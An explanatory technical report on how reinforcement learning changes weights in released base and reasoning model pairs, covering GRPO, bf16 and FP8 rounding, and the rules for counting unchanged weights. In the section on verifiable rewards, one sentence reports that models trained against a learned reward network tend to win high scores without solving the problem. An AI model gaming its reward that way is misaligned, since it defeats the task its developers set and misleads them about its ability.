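# What large-scale reinforcement learning changes in a model's weights: evidence from open base and reasoning model pairs

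## Base models, reasoning models and what it means to compare their weights

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually make one by further training a base model, which has learned to continue text and little else. In the best-known methods, much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. Both models consist of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network computes, and the weights are arranged in the same way in each. When a developer publishes both models, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what the training changed.

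Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for ten published models and found that most weights had not measurably changed, including 86% of those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This is surprising because R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The significance of the unchanged weights depends on what training took place between the two files and on how the files store numbers.

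### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting a network's weights to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel sub-networks, so only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are used for a given token. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this example to show what later training has to add.

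A base model may already have been trained on examples of reasoning. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the data included a good deal of worked mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen. If so, a small weight change would be easier to explain, since the model had part of the ability before reinforcement learning began.

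Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on chosen examples, each a prompt with a good response. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the model learns to predict only the response. Lambert notes that the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. Because the model learns by imitation, a person or a model has to write the responses first.

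In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them, so training needs no example responses to copy. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final result with the known one and gives 1 or 0; for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. R1-Zero also received a format reward for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score these tasks, because in large runs the model being trained tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

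The algorithm that turns these scores into weight updates is, in DeepSeek's case, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of answers, sixteen in the R1-Zero run, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

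Suppose four of sixteen answers are right and only correctness counts. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by pushing a probability far from its old value. If all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

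GRPO also includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. This penalty can't have done much to keep R1-Zero near V3-Base, its base model, because the coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so for nearly all of it the penalty was based on divergence from a recent version of R1-Zero rather than from V3-Base.

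### Which released pairs isolate reinforcement learning

V3-Base and R1-Zero are the cleanest large pair to compare. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning first, so the weight difference (R1-Zero's weights minus V3-Base's) comes entirely from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that DeepSeek built afterwards, went through more stages of training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes them. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a "cold start" set of chains of thought, many of them cleaned-up output from R1-Zero, and then ran GRPO on reasoning problems. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and ran SFT on the combined set. It then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

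What matters for subtraction is that the big SFT stage started again from V3-Base and not from the model that had just written the examples. None of the weight updates from the first two stages survive in R1; those stages reach it only through the text they helped to produce. (Accounts of the cold start disagree, Lambert giving more than 100,000 examples where DeepSeek speaks of thousands. For the weight difference it makes no odds.)

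Subtracting V3-Base's weights from R1's therefore gives the combined change from SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT stage made two to three passes over roughly 800,000 examples, with a learning rate that fell from 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶. The reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps and kept most settings from an earlier stage, which used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. Without the checkpoint between SFT and reinforcement learning, subtraction can't separate their effects. The final 400 steps of reinforcement learning added rewards from models of human preference, so that stage was not entirely RLVR.

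DeepSeek also published six smaller models called R1-Distill, which it made by running SFT on existing Qwen and Llama models with the same 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. They write long chains of thought, so people reasonably call them reasoning models, but their weights differ from those of the original models because of SFT alone. DeepScaleR and similar projects then apply reinforcement learning to a distilled model. Subtracting the distilled model's weights from the final weights, rather than subtracting the original Qwen model's, isolates the changes made by reinforcement learning. Even then, the result describes reinforcement learning on a network that already reasons at length, which may be easier than getting a base model to do so.

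| Earlier model | Later model | Training in between |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT only, on a model already trained to follow instructions |
| The distilled model it started from | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning only |
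| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RLVR (GRPO) on mathematics |

The last pair comes from *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which measures weight changes across a range of models.

Getting the pair wrong is easy and the damage is large, because SFT tends to alter most of a model's stored weights while reinforcement learning leaves most of them alone. Someone who takes R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for a product of reinforcement learning will find changes nearly everywhere and blame the wrong method. The starting file can mislead too. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so subtracting the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B adds in whatever separates those two Qwen models. A subtler case is DeepSeek-V3, which serves as the natural "non-reasoning counterpart" when people compare R1's behaviour. V3 is V3-Base plus its own SFT and reinforcement learning, so R1 minus V3 works out as

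$$(\text{R1} - \text{V3-Base}) - (\text{V3} - \text{V3-Base})$$

which mixes one round of post-training with the negative of another.

The term "reinforcement learning" is also used broadly. Of the ten pairs that Mukherjee and colleagues list under it, six use methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which learn from existing pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert says DPO is not a reinforcement learning algorithm. Eight of the ten start from a model that had already gone through SFT or instruction training. Only R1-Zero starts from a base model and learns from scores on answers it generates during training. The pattern across the ten pairs is therefore evidence about several kinds of post-training, and there is much less evidence about large-scale RLVR from a base model than the length of the list suggests.

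Newer flagship models won't necessarily add to this evidence. Lambert describes a recipe that several developers had adopted by 2026, in which they train specialist models with SFT and heavy reinforcement learning, then combine their skills in one final model through on-policy distillation. During distillation, the final model generates its own text and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on it. Kimi K3 draws on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of such a final model gives the change made by distillation, because the reinforcement learning was done on the specialists.

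### How a file stores a weight

Even a clean pair gives a difference between two sets of rounded numbers. Computers hold a weight in floating-point form, a binary cousin of scientific notation. In the notation of *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026),

$$x = (-1)^s \cdot m \cdot 2^e$$

where $s$ sets the sign, $m$ normally lies between 1 and 2, and $e$ is a whole number. The format that most open models use, bf16, has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent $e$ and seven for the part of $m$ after the leading 1. Seven bits can mark off 128 equal steps between 1 and 2. Since the factor $2^e$ multiplies every step, the steps widen as the number grows. A bf16 weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ sits $2^{e-7}$ from its neighbour, the spacing that *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed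 RL* (2026) gives.

Neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.008 apart just above 1, about 0.00012 apart around 0.02, and less than 0.00001 apart around 0.001. Relative to the number itself, the gap stays between 1/256 and 1/128. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that when a program adds a small update to a bf16 weight and rounds to the nearest value, any update below 1/512 of the weight's size disappears. An update that would change a small weight can therefore be lost when added to a large one.

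Training programs usually guard against that loss by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, where small updates accumulate, and rounding to bf16 to run the model. But a published bf16 file is still a rounded copy. In a comparison of two such files, a weight counts as "unchanged" if both versions round to the same value, so rounding is one possible explanation for the high counts of unchanged weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that a single reinforcement learning step altered only 0.4–0.5% of the bf16 weights in a small Qwen model.

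FP8 stores a number in eight bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two versions and recommends E4M3 for weights. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three bits after the leading 1, which give eight steps between 1 and 2. bf16 has 128, so E4M3 is sixteen times coarser at the same magnitude. Around 0.02, neighbouring E4M3 values are about 0.002 apart, a tenth of the weight. The largest E4M3 value is 448, and schemes built on the format commonly let a block of weights share one scale factor. Comparing two such files requires multiplying the scale factors back in first, because a change in a scale factor can change every weight in its block without changing the eight-bit codes.

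### The tools for looking inside

Training changes a model's weights, but most interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, studies activations. These are the numbers the network computes from its weights and the input text. At every layer, each token has a list of several thousand activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

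A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to something recognisable, such as the text being in French or a calculation having just gone wrong. The further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. An individual activation rarely corresponds to a single meaning, so researchers have to search for these directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common way to search. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ while using only a few at a time:

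$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given token. Researchers read the passages where each $f_i$ is high and try to label what the corresponding direction represents. The labels are their interpretation, and some directions never get a convincing one.

A probe tests only whether a network's activations carry certain information. Researchers collect activations from texts they have already labelled, such as true and false statements, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

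A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations as it generates text to encourage a behaviour, or subtract to suppress it. Researchers can get a vector for double-checking by averaging the activations over passages where the model checks its work and subtracting the average over passages where it doesn't. Because steering changes the computation, successful steering is stronger evidence than a successful probe that the direction is involved in the behaviour.

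Each of these tools fits one network. Researchers train an SAE or a probe on that network's activations, and another network could encode the same fact along a different direction. Most existing tools come from work on base models or on small dense models (those in which every token passes through all the weights), but the systems people most want to understand are now large reasoning models. If reinforcement learning changes little, many of the existing tools might work on them without retraining.

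The share of unchanged weights alone can't establish whether the features, probes and steering vectors that researchers find in a base model still work in the reasoning model built on it. In a model of R1-Zero's size, the remaining 14% comes to more than 90 billion weights, and small changes in many layers can add up to a large change in the activations or cancel out.

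## Counting changed weights in released model pairs

The 86% figure for R1-Zero is a value of update sparsity, which is one minus the share of weights that training changed. For a model with $n$ weights, $\theta^0$ before training and $\theta^1$ after it,

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. If 200 of 1,000 weights differ between the two files, update sparsity is 80%. "Sparse" describes the update and not the model, which has about as many non-zero weights after training as before.

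The formula doesn't specify how far apart two numbers must be to count as different. Researchers have used several rules for this, and the choice of rule can change the result for a single pair of models by more than 20 percentage points.

### A fixed tolerance

Mukherjee and colleagues treat two bf16 values as equal when they differ by 0.00001 or less. They chose this tolerance to allow for limited numerical precision, and note that the neural network library PyTorch uses the same default for checking gradients. By this rule, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights counted as unchanged across their ten model pairs, and 68.5% to 86.0% in the four pairs trained without preference methods such as DPO.

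The paper also examines three models whose developers had published the weights from before SFT, after SFT and at the end of training. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. The next stage left 81.4% unchanged in Tulu 3 8B, 95.2% in Tulu 3 70B and 77.0% in Eurus-2 7B. Only the Eurus-2 stage was reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It used PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps, while the Tulu models were trained with DPO.

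An appendix to the same paper repeats the count on twelve checkpoints with much smaller tolerances, and some of the results change a lot:

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO, an older relative of GRPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
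| Tulu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO, a preference method | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| mistral-orpo-alpha | ORPO, a preference method | 50.4% | 53.2% |

At the smallest tolerance, the twelve checkpoints range from 50.4% to 87.6%. The three largest increases, of 28 to 30 points, all occur in models built on Mistral-7B, so the starting model seems to matter. Other factors must matter too, since the two ORPO models also started from Mistral and their figures rise by only 3 or 4 points.

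The appendix also weakens the paper's statement that at least 68.5% of weights stay the same in every model. Mistral-orpo-alpha, which is missing from the main table, reaches only 53.2% even at the looser tolerance. (One row of the main table seems to have the wrong name, too. It gives 86.5% for a SimPO model made from Llama-3-Instruct, whereas the appendix has 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for a different one.)

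### A tolerance that scales with the weight

*The Path Not Taken* uses a different test. A weight $w$ that becomes $\hat w$ counts as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

The limit is 0.1% of the weight, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, so for bf16 files the test effectively checks whether all sixteen bits match.

The two rules can give different results for small weights. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.0000076 apart. If training moves a weight from one value to the next, the two files differ, but by less than 0.00001, so the fixed tolerance counts the weight as unchanged. A single bf16 step is smaller than the tolerance for any weight below $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002. Smaller weights can move more steps and still count as unchanged. For example, a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002, passing more than a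 hundred bf16 values, without exceeding the tolerance.

The table below gives the smallest increase that counts as a change, in bf16 steps. The last column uses a third rule, which counts only changes of more than 1% of the weight.

| Size of weight | Exact comparison | Fixed tolerance of 0.00001 | More than 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 step | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 0.001 | 1 step | 2 steps | 2 steps |
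| 0.0001 | 1 step | 21 steps | 3 steps |

*The Path Not Taken* warns that a fixed tolerance can also make the opposite error, counting weights as changed when they are equal in bf16. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 0.00001, but both round to 1024 in bf16. This can only happen when the numbers being compared have more precision than bf16. If both files already hold bf16 values, identical entries differ by exactly zero, so the fixed tolerance can only overstate the unchanged share.

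Two models appear in published counts of both kinds. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance to DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, both of which started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Model | Unchanged, exact comparison (*The Path Not Taken*) | Unchanged, fixed tolerance (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder | 45.5% | 70.3% |

The share of changed weights in DeepScaleR is 46.2% by one rule and 22.6% by the other. The two figures measure different quantities, although both papers label their column bf16 sparsity.

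Small weights may not account for the entire gap. If both teams compared the same bf16 values, nearly a quarter of DeepScaleR's weights changed, but by no more than 0.00001, and almost all of those weights must be smaller than 0.002. In a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about 8% of weights would be that small. Either this model has many more tiny weights than that, or the teams' procedures differed in some other way, such as whether they rounded a 32-bit file to bf16 before comparing.

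### Reinforcement learning against SFT

The exact comparison lowers the figures for reinforcement learning but keeps them well above those for SFT. *The Path Not Taken* reports 36.3% to 91.7% unchanged across twelve reinforcement learning pairs, with a mixture-of-experts model at the top, and 0.6% to 18.8% across three SFT pairs. These are some of its results:

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Unchanged |
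|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B-Preview | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 61.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | GRPO | 52.5% |
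| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO | 38.4% |

The two UniReason models make the most useful comparison. They share a base model, were both trained on mathematics, and perform about equally well on it. So the difference between 18.8% and 68.3% can't come from one having learned much more mathematics than the other.

Among the reinforcement learning runs, the three that began from a base model left 68% to 80% of weights unchanged, while the six that began from an R1-Distill model left 36% to 62% unchanged. This may seem surprising, since a distilled model seems to have less to learn. But size may explain the difference as well as the starting point does, because five of the six R1-Distill runs used the 1.5-billion-weight model, and the base models had 8 or 14 billion weights.

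Wu and colleagues found exceptions to the split between SFT and reinforcement learning. In MiniMath, an SFT model, 60.4% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 46.5% in a model trained with the reinforcement learning method GPG. Both figures use the fixed tolerance, so different counting rules don't explain the overlap. Inferring the training method from the count alone would misclassify both models.

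Public checkpoints also differ in more than the training method. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that SFT and reinforcement learning runs usually have different objectives, feedback and learning rates. In their runs, which trained small models to match a larger one, raising the learning rate fivefold cut the share of unchanged weights from 85–90% to 52–60%. Switching between training text written by the small model and text written by the large one had much less effect. Different learning rates could therefore explain some of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning in released models.

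### Stricter rules, other formats

Both rules so far count very small changes, but with a stricter threshold the changed weights can disappear. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor (the array it belongs to). In a full fine-tune of a 14-billion-weight model, no weight moved that far. For a tensor with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 0.0002, twenty times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues use. On this evidence, *What Broke & Why* rejects the idea that reinforcement learning trains a distinct subnetwork, a small set of weights that do all the changing. The objection is fair, because a subnetwork that vanishes when the threshold rises is partly a product of the threshold, but it remains true that only some of the stored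 values differ.

The number format matters at least as much as the threshold. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examines single updates during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. After an update, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights that the training program keeps were unchanged, compared with more than 99% in the bf16 copy, where rounding hid most of the changes.

These figures are for one update. Over a run, small changes to a weight in the same direction can add up until it moves to the next bf16 value, so the 99% figure does not predict how many of a finished model's weights will match their starting values.

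### Which layers change

Reinforcement learning spreads its changes across most layers. Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights by layer and by weight matrix in a DPO model and a PRIME model, and found similar sparsity almost everywhere. The exception was the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a steady range. These hardly changed. In 7-billion-weight models, Wu and colleagues likewise found that the share of changed weights hardly varied with depth in the middle of the network. They also found few changes in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and in the output head, which turns the final activations into token probabilities.

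SFT models in the same analysis had heavily changed output heads, but their normalisation layers were again nearly unchanged. Rounding is therefore a likely reason for the lack of visible change in these layers. In most designs, their weights start pretraining at 1, and most fine-tuning updates are too small for bf16 to record near that value. If rounding is the reason, the result has little to do with reinforcement learning.

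Differences between parts of the network also affect the overall percentage. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes sparsity for each linear module (a single weight matrix, such as one in an attention layer) and then averages the results, so a small module counts as much as a large one. If one matrix has a million weights, half of them unchanged, and another has nine million, 90% of them unchanged, then 86% of all the weights are unchanged, but the average of the two matrices' percentages is 70%. This method also leaves out the embeddings and the normalisation layers, which reinforcement learning changes least.

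### Longer training

To see whether the share of changed weights keeps growing with more training, Mukherjee and colleagues tracked it through 21 saved checkpoints of a PRIME run. Sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, fell at first and then flattened out near 80%. Between consecutive checkpoints, about 7% of weights changed on average. Over 20 intervals that adds up to 140%, but only about a fifth of the weights differed at the end, so many must have changed repeatedly.

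The paper reports that 20% of weights differed after training, 72% never changed, and 8% changed during training but returned to their original values. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints counts that 8% as unchanged.

The paper conjectures that training length matters mostly early on, based on the flattening and on R1-Zero's similar figure after a much longer run. It considers it possible but less likely that all the models are undertrained and that sparsity would fall with substantially more training.

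The ProRL checkpoints lend some support to that possibility. They were trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 3,000 steps, and *The Path Not Taken* finds 38.4% of weights unchanged in the first version and 36.3% in the second. The paper estimates that R1-Zero trained for 8,000 steps, over twenty times as many as PRIME, which implies that the PRIME run had fewer than 400. The counting rule can't explain the difference in unchanged weights, because the released PRIME model still has 75.3% unchanged at the smallest tolerance.

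DeepScaleR, Archer-Code and DeepCoder are closer comparisons for ProRL because they started from the same distilled model, and the same paper counted their changes by the same rule. Between 45.5% and 53.8% of their weights were unchanged, a larger share than in ProRL. However, ProRL differs from them in data as well as training length. It trained on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, while the other three trained on mathematics or code alone, and a wider range of tasks may change more weights in the same number of steps.

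Checkpoints from within a single run avoid that problem. *PRISM* (2026) tracked Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H models through reinforcement learning, counting a weight as changed once it had moved by more than 1% of its original size. About 1.5% of weights had changed at step 20 and 5–6% at step 960. The changed share grew only about fourfold over a 48-fold increase in steps, so growth slowed a great deal, but new weights were still crossing the threshold late in the run. The share grew almost identically whether reinforcement learning began from the base model or from one that had first gone through an extra stage of training.

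Wu and colleagues also found that sparsity fell steadily over PPO training in models with 1 and 4 billion weights. Accuracy rose and fell over the same checkpoints, so the share of changed weights can keep growing without the model improving at its task. Together, these runs suggest that the number of changed weights keeps rising, but more slowly over time. The evidence for a fixed ceiling is one short PRIME run, and ProRL makes it doubtful that 20% is a general limit.

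### Size, direction and effect

A count treats a weight that moved by one bf16 step the same as one that doubled, so models with similar counts can differ greatly in how far their weights moved. In the appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, 28% of the weights in Eurus-7b-kto and 32% of those in deepseek-math-7b-rl had changed at the smallest tolerance. About six in seven of the changed weights in the Eurus model had moved by 0.00001 or less, while almost none of those in the DeepSeek model had moved that little.

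Counting changed weights also leaves out the direction of the changes. DeepScaleR and RLinf-math-1.5B were both trained from the same model on mathematics with GRPO, and their sparsity is fairly similar, at 77.4% and 70.9% by the fixed tolerance. Yet Wu and colleagues compared the two weight differences layer by layer and found them close to orthogonal, meaning that training had changed the two models' weights in almost unrelated directions.

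The effect on the model's computation depends on how the changes combine, which update sparsity doesn't measure. For example, one row of a weight matrix might multiply 4,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, by 4,000 weights and add up the results. If training moves 600 of those weights up or down by 0.00012, about one bf16 step for a weight of 0.02, update sparsity is 85%. If each change has the same sign as its input, the output rises by $600 \times 0.00012$, or about 0.07. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift the output by $\sqrt{600} \times 0.00012$, or about 0.003.

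## DeepSeek-V3-Base against DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and other mixture-of-experts pairs

R1-Zero is the largest model that Mukherjee and colleagues compared with its starting point, nearly ten times the size of the next one. Training changed 14% of its 671 billion weights, or about 94 billion, which is more than a 70-billion-weight Llama model has in total. If changed weights are equally common throughout the model, they make up roughly 5 billion of the 37 billion weights that each token uses.

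The total number of weights used to calculate that percentage is slightly uncertain, but this makes little difference. The V3 files that DeepSeek published contain 685 billion weights, including a 14-billion-weight module for predicting several tokens at once. If the count included this module and reinforcement learning never changed it, the unchanged share of the main model would be 85.7%.

### The training between the two files

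Mukherjee and colleagues took their estimate of 8,000 training steps from a graph in an earlier version of *DeepSeek-R1*, but the revised version gives 10,400. Each step used 512 answers, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers in all. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

The learning rate was 3×10⁻⁶, six times the rate in Mukherjee and colleagues' own PRIME and DPO runs. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that the model can move far from its first reference model over thousands of steps. DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model in its weak KL penalty to leave the model room to explore while keeping training stable.

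R1-Zero's training left 86.0% of the weights unchanged, against 77.0% for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME. This is unexpected because R1-Zero had a long run with a fairly high learning rate and a weak constraint on drift from the starting model, which ought to change more weights. Model size and number format may each be part of the explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues noticed that larger models within a family tend to keep more weights unchanged.

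### Both models came out in FP8

Mukherjee and colleagues state that all their models are in bf16, but DeepSeek did not release V3-Base or R1-Zero in that format. In its notes for V3-Base, DeepSeek explains that it provides only FP8 weights because it trained the model in FP8, and it offers a script to convert them to bf16. DeepSeek also labels the R1-Zero files on Hugging Face as FP8.

The count was therefore probably made from converted copies. Mukherjee and colleagues don't say which copies they used, but a Hugging Face account called opensourcerelease has posted both models, as *DeepSeek-V3-Base-bf16* and *DeepSeek-R1-Zero-bf16*. Converting a file to bf16 can't restore detail already lost in FP8.

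DeepSeek's *README WEIGHTS* describes how to recover the weights. The file divides each weight matrix into blocks of 128 × 128, and each block has one 32-bit scale $s$. For every weight in the block the file holds an eight-bit code $q$, and the recovered weight is

$$\hat w = s \cdot q$$

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) confirms that DeepSeek used the same block size for weights in FP8 training. Usually, $s$ is the largest weight in the block divided by 448, the E4M3 maximum.

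Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.1, so that $s$ is about 0.000223. A weight of 0.02 is then 89.6 scale units. The nearest code is 88, which decodes to 0.0196, and the codes on either side are 80 and 96. Adjacent codes are therefore about 0.0018 apart in weight, roughly fifteen times the bf16 gap at that size. If training raised the weight from 0.0200 to 0.0204, more than three bf16 steps, the weight stored in FP8 would not change.

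When a weight moves by less than one FP8 step, the chance that its code changes is about the movement divided by the step size. So if the scales stayed fixed, 14% changed codes could mean that nearly every weight moved by about a seventh of an FP8 step. That is about two bf16 steps, so a bf16 comparison of the same training would have found hardly any unchanged weights. The same 14% could also come from a minority of weights that moved a lot while the rest stayed still.

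The shared scale can also cause the opposite error, making unchanged weights look changed. Suppose training moves the block's largest weight from 0.100 to 0.101 and leaves the weight of 0.02 alone. The scale grows by 1%. The smaller weight keeps its code of 88, but its recovered value rises from 0.0196 to 0.0198. That difference is twenty times the tolerance used in the R1-Zero count. Nearly every weight above 0.001 in the block will look altered in the same way, so one real change can produce up to 16,384 apparent ones.

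The result itself puts a limit on this second error. With 86% of weights unchanged, no more than about one block in seven can have had a scale shift of that size, assuming the comparison multiplied the scales in. In most blocks, then, the largest weight hardly moved. This also counts against the extreme version of the first error, because a movement of a seventh of a step in every weight would have changed nearly every scale by about 1%. A milder version is still possible, in which many ordinary weights moved and the largest ones stayed put. (If the comparison used the bare codes and skipped the scales, the limit doesn't hold.)

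A recount would have to include the share of blocks whose scale changed, and then the share of codes that changed in the remaining blocks. It would still miss changes too small for FP8 to record. Finding those would require the higher-precision weights from DeepSeek's own training run. Comparing the bf16 copies with smaller tolerances wouldn't reveal them. Mukherjee and colleagues try smaller tolerances for other models in an appendix, but leave out R1-Zero.

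There is direct evidence that FP8 hides a great deal. The single-update counts in *SparseRL-Sync* for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, cover FP16 and FP8 as well as 32-bit and bf16 numbers. The researchers had a practical aim: they wanted to send only the changed weights from the machines that train the model to the machines that generate its answers. The visible share of changes depended almost entirely on the format:

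| Number format | Weights changed by one update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16, which has three more bits than bf16 after the leading 1 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

About nine in ten of the changes visible in bf16 were not visible in FP8. The ratio may differ for a finished run, but this loss is a good reason not to compare R1-Zero's 86% with bf16 figures for other models.

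The FP8 count is still the right one for some purposes. Anyone who runs the released R1-Zero runs the FP8 weights, so whatever makes it behave differently from V3-Base must be in the visible differences between the files. Rounding to FP8 can also preserve most of the effect of a coordinated change to all the weights, even when most of the rounded weights match the original. For example, suppose 4,000 weights of about 0.02 feed one output, every input equals 1, and training raises each weight by 0.00025. With the exact weights, the output rises by 1.0. In FP8, about 14% of the weights rise by a full step of 0.0018 and the others stay the same, so the output rises by $560 \times 0.0018$, which is also about 1.0.

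The 86% figure is decent evidence about the released files but much weaker evidence about the training. It doesn't establish that 577 billion weights played no part in what R1-Zero learned.

### Two more mixture-of-experts measurements

The highest unchanged share in *The Path Not Taken*, 91.7%, comes from its only mixture-of-experts pair: Qwen3-30B-A3B and UloRL-A3B, the model that GRPO training on mathematics made from it. That leaves about 2.5 billion changed weights out of 30 billion. The figure is more comparable with those for dense models than R1-Zero's is, because the same team applied the same rule to all of them:

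| Starting model | Type | Trained model | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | Polaris-4B-Preview | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Dense | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Dense | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | UloRL-A3B | 91.7% |

The architecture may not be the cause, since this is only one model and also the largest of the four. The runs may also differ in length and learning rate. UloRL-A3B started from a model that Qwen had already trained to reason, so it is weaker evidence than R1-Zero of what it takes to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

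*SparseRL-Sync* includes measurements of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a model of R1-Zero's size. DeepSeek made it by training V3-Base on a further 839 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. The first update left at least 98% of the bf16 weights unchanged, and within a handful of steps the share rose to 99.5% or more.

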